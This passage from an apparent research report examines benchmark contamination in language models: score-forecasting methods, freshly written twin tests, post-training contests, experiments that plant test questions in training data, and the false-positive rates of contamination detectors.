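An earlier method, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), forecasts a model's score from its score on a second benchmark that tests the same skill. It fits a curve to the scores of 20 reference models on both benchmarks, then uses the curve to convert a score on the second benchmark into an expected score on the original. In the paper's illustration, a suspect model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which gives an expected score of 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% there, so its estimated inflation is 35 points. To estimate how much of that could be chance, *ConStat* repeats the calculation with random resamples of both the questions and the reference models, which accounts for some of the uncertainty in the forecast as well as luck on the questions.

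A gap can mean different things depending on the second benchmark. If it contains the original questions in different words, a gap suggests that the model memorised the wording. If it contains new questions of the same type, a gap can also mean that the model learned the content of the original questions but cannot solve others like them. A separately designed benchmark gives the weakest evidence, since even an honest model may be better at one style of question than another.

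Dekoninck and colleagues count any such inflation as contamination, whatever caused it. Under the narrower definition used here, a gap is evidence of contamination but not proof, because intensive practice on similar problems could also produce one.

The method needs reference models with honest scores. The paper acknowledges that it cannot guarantee this, but points out that contaminated reference models only make the test more conservative. That protects innocent developers, but it also hides contamination. Suppose honest models that score 60% on the second benchmark would score 50% on the original, but every reference model has seen the original and scores 60% on both. The curve will then predict 60% on the original. A new model with the same 10 points of inflation will match the prediction, and an honest new model that scores 50% will appear to underperform.

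The paper's remedy is to test each reference model against the others and discard any that look suspicious, which works only if most of them are clean. BenchPress has the same weakness, because it learns from published scores however developers obtained them. If a company trained a model on all the popular benchmarks, BenchPress would correctly predict a sixth inflated score from five others. The equivalent in chess is a player who cheats in every game and whose rating already reflects the cheating.

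### Freshly written twins

A twin test avoids most of the forecasting problem by comparing the model with itself. Testers write new questions that match the old benchmark in style and difficulty, keep them private and give the model both sets. If the model from the example scores 75% on the old questions and 74% on 500 new ones, its ability is real and the forecast was wrong. If it scores 61% on the new ones, the gap is 14 points. The sampling error on the difference between two such scores is about 2.9 points, so *z* is 4.8. This calculation no longer includes the 8-point uncertainty about the model's ability.

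Uncertainty about whether the two tests are equally hard replaces it. If this uncertainty adds a standard deviation of 3 points, *z* falls to 3.3, which is still much stronger evidence than the original 1.8.

The best-known early twin was GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school arithmetic problems modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then checked the match in several ways:

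- Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was perhaps slightly easier.
- Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k, because they were too old or used older data, did about equally well on both tests.

The last check is the most useful, because problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a machine. But it relied on two weak models, and the paper describes the tests' distributions as highly similar rather than identical.

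The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. For a model scoring about 70%, the sampling error on the difference between two tests of this size is roughly 1.9 points, so luck could easily explain a 2-point gap but is unlikely to explain an 8-point one. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, which is more convincing than one bad result. The scores were still mostly real; Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

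The leading models of the time showed almost no gap, but they may still have seen GSM8k. A model that can solve any school arithmetic problem will do equally well on both tests even if it has memorised one of them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone. So a twin test measures how much a score overstates ability, and it cannot detect contamination that doesn't raise the score.

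A twin is also useful only until models train on it. Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to outside companies to test proprietary models, and they promised to publish the full set by June 2025 at the latest. After publication, new models can train on the twin as easily as on the original.

### Contests held after training

Mathematics competitions produce new questions every year, so nobody needs to commission them. A contest held after a model's release is a post-cutoff test, because the model cannot have trained on it. For *MathArena* (2025), Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on new competitions within hours or days of the problems becoming public. They evaluated over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

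They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). To allow for one year being harder, they treated a 2024 score and a 2025 score as equivalent if both put a human contestant at the same percentile. By this standard, many models did too well on the 2024 contest, often by 10 to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did too well by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student tournament whose problems are probably less common in training data.

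For a single model, the smaller gaps prove little. Each of these contests has 30 problems, and every model attempted each problem four times. Balunovic and colleagues treat the resulting 120 answers as independent, which gives a model at 60% a standard deviation of 4.5 points. But four attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the standard deviation would be 8.9 points. The difference between two contests therefore has a standard deviation between 6 and 13 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be luck.

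The same gap in many models is better evidence than a gap in one, but all the models faced the same problems. If the 2025 AIME happened to suit people better than machines, every model's score would drop, and the adjustment for human performance would not correct for this. The HMMT result makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

A new contest can also contain problems that were already online. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 2025 AIME problems online in similar form, compared with one from HMMT. Most were easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results. Another limit is that the best models in the study averaged about 91% on four contests with numerical answers, which leaves a new model little room for a surprising jump.

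### How fast honest scores rise

Every forecast depends on how much progress the forecaster expects since the last comparable model, and recent progress has been very fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured it for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

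Benchmark scores can rise just as sharply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The average gain was 3 points a month, although the test conditions were not identical. At that pace, the 15-point surprise in the worked example equals five months of ordinary progress, and a forecast based on spring models could be off by that much by autumn.

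We can't tell from these two scores how much of the rise was honest, because later models may have seen some of the questions. The 2025 HMMT contest gives cleaner evidence. Balunovic and colleagues found that models from before September 2024 scored less than 10% on it, and that scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before answering. Models released before the contest could not have trained on its problems, so their improvement was real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but its data mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

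Even specialists have trouble predicting how fast AI will improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a forecaster who works at METR, describes a prediction made when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster's median guess was 24. Within about a month, that guess seemed much too low. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so the original guess may have been better than the forecaster feared.

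The trend is easier to estimate than any one model's position on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal jumps in time horizon are also not equally impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

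If a model has become more capable in general, its scores should rise on most benchmarks, as BenchPress's first factor implies. Rapid progress therefore doesn't explain a score 15 points higher than expected on one mathematics benchmark if the model hasn't improved on other tests of similar mathematics. That jump needs a different explanation, perhaps contamination or a grading error.

### Six thousand chances to be surprised

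Critics rarely choose a model and a benchmark in advance. They look through the results and notice the strangest one, much as Kramnik noticed the 46 games. If 200 models each have scores on 30 benchmarks, there are 6,000 scores. Even if every model is honest and every forecast has the right margin of error, about six scores should be high enough that an honest model would reach them only once in 1,000 tries. More than 200 should be at least as surprising as the 75% in the worked example. A collection of that size is realistic, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered 4,493 scores before filtering them.

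One way to allow for the search is to flag a score only if an honest model would be very unlikely to reach it. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm among 6,000 scores below 5% requires a threshold of about 1 in 120,000 for each score, or a *z* of 4.3. If the forecast is uncertain by 8 points, a model expected to score 60% would have to score about 96% to be flagged. That standard would miss nearly all real contamination, so it makes more sense to treat a surprising score as a reason to run a twin test than as proof.

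The surprises will also cluster, because one model's scores tend to rise together. A new model that is better than anyone expected may produce a dozen surprises at once, while other months produce none. The average is still six, but treating the surprises as independent would greatly exaggerate the case against that model. A fairer comparison would follow Rosenthal's approach to Nakamura's streaks by simulating many honest leaderboards, with the correlations included, and checking whether the real one has more extreme scores than they do.

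Developers can also select results before outsiders see them. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. It has no fixed questions, so it isn't strictly a benchmark, but selection affects its ratings in the same way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site had let some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

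Researchers tested how much a second attempt can raise a score by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that published only the higher rating would have gained 17 points without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

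The paper's simulations suggest that testing more variants brings larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone adds less than either figure. If the margins for the identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants should score about two standard deviations, or 21 points, above their average. Any further gain has to come from real differences between the variants, in which case the company has partly just chosen a better model.

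On the 500-question benchmark, the best of 27 equally able variants would score about 4.4 points above their average by luck, or less if the variants tend to fail on the same questions. Private testing on that scale could therefore explain less than a third of the 15-point surprise. But the forecast is already uncertain by 8 points, so an extra 4.4 points would raise the chance of an honest model reaching 75% from 1 in 28 to about 1 in 11.

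## Experiments that plant test questions in training data

Maharaj and colleagues assumed that Nakamura was certain to produce his streak if he cheated. The equivalent assumption for benchmarks is that a model trained on the test is certain to score far above its forecast. The probability of such a jump given contamination is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. If that probability is small, the jump is weak evidence of contamination, even if uncontaminated models rarely show one. Researchers can estimate the probability by planting test questions in a model's training data and measuring how much the score rises.

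Training on test questions raises some models' scores much more than others'. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that, after intensive training on test items, one model gained 78.7 points on the RepliQA benchmark and another gained 1.9.

### Copies, model size and dilution

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They divided the questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and planted the others at random positions, between 4 and 144 times each. A model's score on the unseen group shows roughly what it would have scored on the others if they hadn't been planted.

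The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. This is the Chinchilla ratio, named after the model whose developers recommended it.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
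| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Planting four copies of each test question in the training data added 6 percentage points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to each of the two largest models' scores. The largest model answered 68% of the questions correctly with the leak, but it would still have answered 52% correctly without it, some of them by guessing.

Many developers now train on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and the extra text reduces the effect of leaked questions. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but made no detectable difference at 15 times the ratio. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens, about seven times the ratio. Four copies then added about 1 point, and 144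 copies added 19. In the largest model in the table, which was almost the same size, four copies had added 15.6 points.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. How well a model memorised a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training set. We could therefore infer little about a score from proof that the developer's data contained four copies of the test. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model was certainly contaminated, but contamination accounted for almost none of its score.

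### What later training does to a leak

Leaked test questions raise a model's scores most just after the model has seen them. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and showed it four benchmarks four times each. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then trained it on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, its scores were no longer significantly different, statistically, from those of a model that hadn't seen the benchmarks.

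The benefit of even a heavy leak can disappear completely if the model then trains on enough new text. The smallest model in the experiment saw some questions 144 times early in training, but showed no benefit after training on a further five times the Chinchilla amount of data. When the later training reused the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, some of the benefit remained.

Test copies raise scores for longer when they are scattered through training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, planted translation tests at various points in the 325 billion tokens used to train models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the translations in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. In one case, 100 copies planted early raised the score by about 70 points at first, but the gain fell to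 about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Copies scattered through training left larger gains at the end than copies planted early or late. A test that people repost all over the web is likely to be scattered through a model's training data in the same way.

Developers usually follow this first stage, called pretraining, with further training on chosen tasks, which can restore a score advantage from leaked test questions after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining and planted five copies of the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test MBPP near the start. By the end of this stage, contaminated and clean versions of the models scored about the same. The researchers then trained both versions further on clean practice problems.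 After that, the contaminated versions scored higher by more than 2 points in every reported comparison but one, and by as much as 4.

These gaps are small enough for luck to matter. By the paper's formula, the difference between two scores near 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The consistent direction across models is more convincing than any single gap, though the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

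The kind of further training mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, widened the gap only on the contaminated tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, also gave the contaminated versions an advantage, though a smaller one, on related tests that the researchers had not planted. Some of that gain may therefore be real skill learned from the leaked questions.

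Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that fine-tuning can also remove the benefit of a leak. They planted a mathematics test in the training data of small models, then fine-tuned the models on the test's official practice problems. Fine-tuning made models better at predicting the test solutions if they had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, and worse if they had seen more than 10. The heavily contaminated models apparently lost memorised solutions faster than they learned mathematics. The two studies used different doses and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a critic can't assume that later training always increases the benefit or always removes it.

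### When the model must write the answer

Choosing among four options takes much less memorization than reproducing a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and trained separate models with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set in their training data. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies, their scores stayed near those of models trained with no copies, which were close to zero. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum.

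The leak had a measurable effect on the models long before it raised the score. After training on a single copy, the models still could not write out the reference solutions, but almost all of them could predict those solutions better than unlimited training on clean text would have allowed, according to the researchers' extrapolation.

The longer a memorised solution is, the more likely a model is to make a mistake in reproducing it. A model with a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of a model that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, to the level of a clean model. Models that had seen 10 copies or fewer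 lost only about half of their already tiny scores.

To inflate scores much, a leak also has to include the answers along with the questions. In Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiments, planting the original sentences with their translations inflated scores by up to 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. Planting only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. Finding only a benchmark's questions in the training data is therefore weaker evidence of an inflated score than finding the questions with their answers.

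### Leaks in different words

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers in them, and their contaminated models' scores fell to nearly zero. But these models could barely solve competition problems to begin with, so they had little ability to apply a memorised solution to a new version. More capable models can benefit from a leak that doesn't match the test word for word.

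Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used 2,048 newly invented programming tasks. Each task had four answer choices, and a model could know the right one only if its training data had contained an arbitrary fact about that task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, teaching each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then score every task with and without the leak, and ability could not explain the difference in scores.

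Singh used Mistral 7B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Although each training record appeared 32 times, the leak added only 3.2 to 10.7 points to scores that started at about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gains were almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 points when he kept the tasks' structure but changed the names of tables and fields. The size of the gains partly reflects Singh's settings, which scaled the changes from fine-tuning to less than half their normal strength.

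In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on rewritten questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The model's score rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half it had not seen. Training on rewritten logic puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, barely helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by almost 9 points.

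Spiesberger and colleagues then tried an amount of contamination based on how often they had found such rewrites of another benchmark's questions in real training data. It raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The exposure was heavy, because four rewrites of each of 125 questions made up 5% of the fine-tuning data and training made ten passes through it, so each question appeared 40 times in some form. In the Olmo run, part of the gap between the contaminated and clean models came from a decline in the clean model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

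The gains on unseen questions are a problem for twin tests. If training on leaked questions teaches a model to handle their style, the model will also do better on new questions in that style. The gap between old and new questions could then be close to zero even if the leak added 20 points to both. Whether those points count as inflation depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A model may have learned to solve MuSR stories in general without gaining the broader reasoning ability that people take a high score to show.

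### From a measured gain to a likelihood ratio

In the worked example, the model scored 75%, and the scores of uncontaminated models had a standard deviation of 8.3 points around the forecast of 60%. If a leak adds *g* points, the scores of contaminated models should centre on 60 + *g*.

Bordt and colleagues' largest model gained 15.6 points from four copies. If the suspect model gained as much, it would score 75% or more about 53% of the time, compared with 3.5% for an honest model, a likelihood ratio of 15. But this counts every score from 75% upwards, including scores around 90% that a leak would make much more likely and that the model did not get. Since we know the exact score, it is better to compare how probable each hypothesis makes 75% itself:

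likelihood ratio = exp[(15² − (15 − *g*)²) / (2 × 8.3²)]

For a gain of 15.6 points, this is 5.1. The table gives both versions for leaks of different strengths.

| Gain from the leak | Chance of 75% or more | Ratio for 75% or more | Ratio for exactly 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.6% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 points | 11% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 27% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 15.6 points | 53% | 15 | 5.1 |
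| 30 points | 96% | 27 | 1.0 |

A leak that adds 30 points explains a score of 75% no better than honesty does, because 75% is as far below the 90% expected with the leak as it is above the 60% expected without it. The same effect limited the likelihood ratio for Nakamura's streak. For a score of exactly 75%, the highest ratio that any fixed gain can produce is about 5.1, and uncertainty about the gain can only lower that maximum. If half of contaminated models gained 1 point and half gained 15.6, the ratio would be about 3.2.

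At the other end of the table, a leak that adds 1 point to the score barely changes the odds. The gain can be this small because the training data diluted the leak, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, or because only part of the test leaked. If a model saw a tenth of the questions and gained 15.6 points on those, its overall score would rise by only 1.6 points. So an unremarkable score is hardly any evidence that a model hasn't seen test questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, make the general point that if seeing a question doesn't change a model's observable behaviour, no test of that behaviour can reveal that the model saw it.

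The twin test in the same example showed a gap of 14 points between the old and new questions, with an uncertainty of about 4.2 points. If a leak adds 15.6 points to the old questions and nothing to the new ones, the likelihood ratio is roughly 250. If the leak raises scores equally on both sets, as it did with MuSR, a 14-point gap is no evidence of a leak.

The size of the gain can also help distinguish deliberate contamination from accidents. Suppose accidents typically add 1 point and deliberate training adds 15.6. A score of 75% is then about four times as likely after deliberate training, so odds of nine to one in favour of an accident would fall to about two to one. Real accidents may add much more than 1 point, which would weaken the inference.

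Even a deliberate leak does not raise every score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. This model's average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, but both scored 77.5% on one mathematics contest, AMC23. Clean training produced a larger gain in a third version, which was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 8 points higher than the contaminated model.

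### Applying the results to frontier models

The experiments that planted tests during pretraining used models with at most 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading laboratories' models. A leak probably inflates scores more in a larger model. In the translation experiments, the larger model's scores were inflated on average 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's, and even a single copy affected it more.

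More training data should weaken the effect of leaked questions, but the largest models do not always have much more data for their size. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is less than twice the Chinchilla ratio and well short of the multiples at which Bordt and colleagues saw the effect disappear. They estimated forgetting in such models from weight decay, a part of training that gradually shrinks the influence of old data. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten only the first 10% of its training data, compared with the first 40% for OLMo-7B. They could test the method experimentally only on their smallest model.

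A strong model also has less room to gain from seeing a benchmark. If it can already solve 90% of the questions, it can gain at most 10 points, and it would have got many of the memorised answers right anyway. Most of the models in these experiments started far lower, and Schaeffer and colleagues' models started near zero.

Training recipes also differ. Kocyigit and Yildirim's reinforcement learning was a single pass through one set of practice problems, while developers of reasoning models do far more of it, on many kinds of task. We don't know whether the additional training would restore the effect of an earlier leak, suppress it, or make it irrelevant by teaching the model to solve the questions itself.

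The experimenters also chose how many copies of the test questions to plant, when to train the model on them and whether to include the answers. These details can change the gain in score from 1 point to more than 15, and an outsider usually doesn't know them. A developer who set out to cheat would know them, and could adjust them until the score was high enough to impress people without looking suspicious.

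## How often contamination tests are wrong

A high score can have many causes, so investigators also look for more direct signs that a model has seen a benchmark. For example, if a model can recite the second half of a competition problem after reading the first, mathematical skill is a poor explanation. But language models learn to predict text, and they sometimes complete passages they have never seen, so a contamination test can produce false positives. To interpret a test result with Bayes' rule, investigators need both the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of clean cases it flags, and its power, which is the probability that it detects contamination when it is present.

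### Recitation, likelihood and order

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first part of a question, perhaps 60% of its words, and compares what the model writes next with the real ending. The strict version requires an exact match, while looser versions accept a large overlap.

Other tests use the probability that a model assigns to each word of a text, which tends to be higher if the model trained on that text. The simplest test averages this probability over the whole text. Another, called Min-K%, averages it over only the least probable words, because any model can easily predict stock phrases.

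*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify which code files a model had trained on. The organisers kept only files that a simple word-counting program had sorted wrongly, so entrants couldn't succeed just by noticing that the seen and unseen files used different words. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen file above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the model StarCoder2-3B, the simple average scored 0.594 and Min-K% scored 0.597. The winning entry scored 0.773, but it also uses the model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot access in a closed model.

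A third approach uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test with a guaranteed false-positive rate, as long as every order was equally likely when the benchmark's makers arranged the questions. To measure the test's power, they planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared 10 to 100 times, with *p*-values of about 2 in 100 billion or less. In a further experiment, it began to work reliably at around four copies.

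The guarantee fails if the published order has a pattern, such as numbered questions or duplicates placed together. Oren and colleagues found signs of this in MMLU, a collection of 57 exams. On 14 of them, the test flagged models that could not have seen the questions because the models were too old or had trained only on medical papers.

Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Oren and colleagues tested five public models on seven other benchmarks, and one of the 35 results looked suspicious. Mistral-7B had a *p*-value of 0.001 on a set of school science questions. Even if all the models were clean, there would be about a 3.4% chance of at least one *p*-value that low. The researchers advised caution and did not present the result as proof.

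### Completing text that a model has never seen

Some completion methods succeed whether or not the model has seen the text. One such method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It works on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may well have memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that it also works with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

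They argue that testers should always run the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. When they gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it correctly supplied the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent recitations were therefore just good predictions.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) made the same comparison for mathematics benchmarks. The audit covered seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Qwen3, two that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models, and Olmo 3. It compared their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with their results on clean controls, the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. All seven models predate the 2026 contest, but the Qwen3 and Olmo models do not predate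 the 2025 one, so Anand also reports results for 2026 alone.

Anand cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and asked each model to continue. No model completed any control exactly when the cut was at 40% or 60%, but at 80% the models exactly completed 8.6% of the controls on average, or 6.2% for the 2026 contest alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", which may be all that is left in the last 20% of the words. Under a looser criterion, which counts a continuation as a match if its ROUGE-L score (a measure of shared word sequences) is at least 0.75, 2.1% of the controls were flagged at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

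The number of missing words also made a large difference on MATH-500. The table shows the share of problems that the looser criterion flagged at a 60% cut, for the most often flagged model and for Olmo 3.

| Words left to complete | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 3.8% |
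| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% |

Across the seven models, endings of eight words or fewer produced between 49% and 73% of the flags. Anand had expected stock phrases, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", to account for at least 30% of them, but they accounted for only 21%. More often, the ending was predictable from the first part of the problem, for instance because it repeated a quantity already defined there.

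Anand compared the models with each other to remove flags of this kind. If models from other families could also complete a problem, its ending was probably easy to guess. Anand therefore counted only the problems on which the other families did badly. This left 11.4% flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model, compared with at most 1.6% for each of the other five models. The two Qwen2.5 models were also the only ones to complete any problem with 25 or more words missing. This is good evidence that they had seen some of MATH-500. However, the comparison would also remove the flags for a problem that every family had memorised.

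The audit also found signs that the test misses contamination. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from it completed only 2.6%, and 1.6% of the problems remained after the comparison with other model families. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from what its predecessor was trained on, but nobody has shown that it does, so Anand treats this as a possible miss.

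Anand searched the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor for passages from MATH-500. The looser criterion flagged 1 of 28 problems that appeared in a large collection of web text and 16 of 163 that appeared in neither that collection nor the predecessor's data. If the flags came from memory, we would expect the first group to be flagged more often. The search is only a rough check, because Olmo 3's own data differ and its developers removed the benchmark from the later stages of training.

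### How much a flag is worth

At a 60% cut, the looser criterion flagged 22.6% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 6.7% of the clean controls. The ratio is

22.6 / 6.7 ≈ 3.4

If the model had seen every MATH-500 problem and the AIME problems were a fair comparison, this would estimate the likelihood ratio for a single flagged problem. A flag would then raise the probability that the model had seen a particular problem from, for example, 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 46% (odds of 3.4 to 4).

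The estimate is very rough because the 6.7% comes from only four of 60 problems. Its 95% margin of error runs from about 2.6% to 16%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8.6. The 22.6% also mixes problems the model had seen with problems it had not, in unknown proportions. If it had seen only half of them, the test would have to flag 38.5% of that half to produce the same overall rate, and the ratio would be 5.7.

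The AIME problems are also not a close match for MATH-500. If the endings of the AIME problems are harder to guess, even a clean model would have more flags on MATH-500 than on the controls. This seems to have happened. The smaller DeepSeek model had 5.8% of MATH-500 flagged and 1.7% of the controls, a ratio of about 3.5, although it showed almost no recall once Anand compared it with other families. Three other models had no controls flagged, which makes their ratios infinite. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish the model with the strongest signs of contamination from models with hardly any.

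The mismatch also makes it wrong to multiply the ratio once for every flagged problem. If MATH-500's endings are easier to guess than the controls', that one difference could account for many of the flags. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 113 flagged problems, so multiplying would give an enormous ratio of 3.4^113.

Exact matches are better evidence. The same model completed 8.8% of MATH-500 exactly and none of the 60 controls. A true match rate of up to about 6% on controls could still produce no matches in 60 tries, so from this model alone the ratio might be as low as 1.5. Anand pools all seven models, which gives no matches in 420 tries and an upper limit of 0.9% for the control rate. That would make the ratio about 10 or more, but the 420 tries repeat the same 60 problems seven times, so the real uncertainty is larger.

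### Worse than always answering no

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three more elaborate methods on models whose training data are at least partly known. Such datasets usually have a training part for developers to use and a test part for evaluation. The researchers used each method to judge whether a model had trained on a given part, and only 201 of the 335 judgments were correct.

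| Method | Correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | Needs unseen text of exactly the same kind |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | Needs more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts |

LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of suspect questions by combining many likelihood scores and comparing the results with those for a set of unseen questions. It can work well when both sets come from the same source. But the training and test parts of a benchmark may differ in difficulty or style, and that difference can cause a false positive. The method flagged OLMo 2 as having trained on the training parts of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, though the model had trained on neither.

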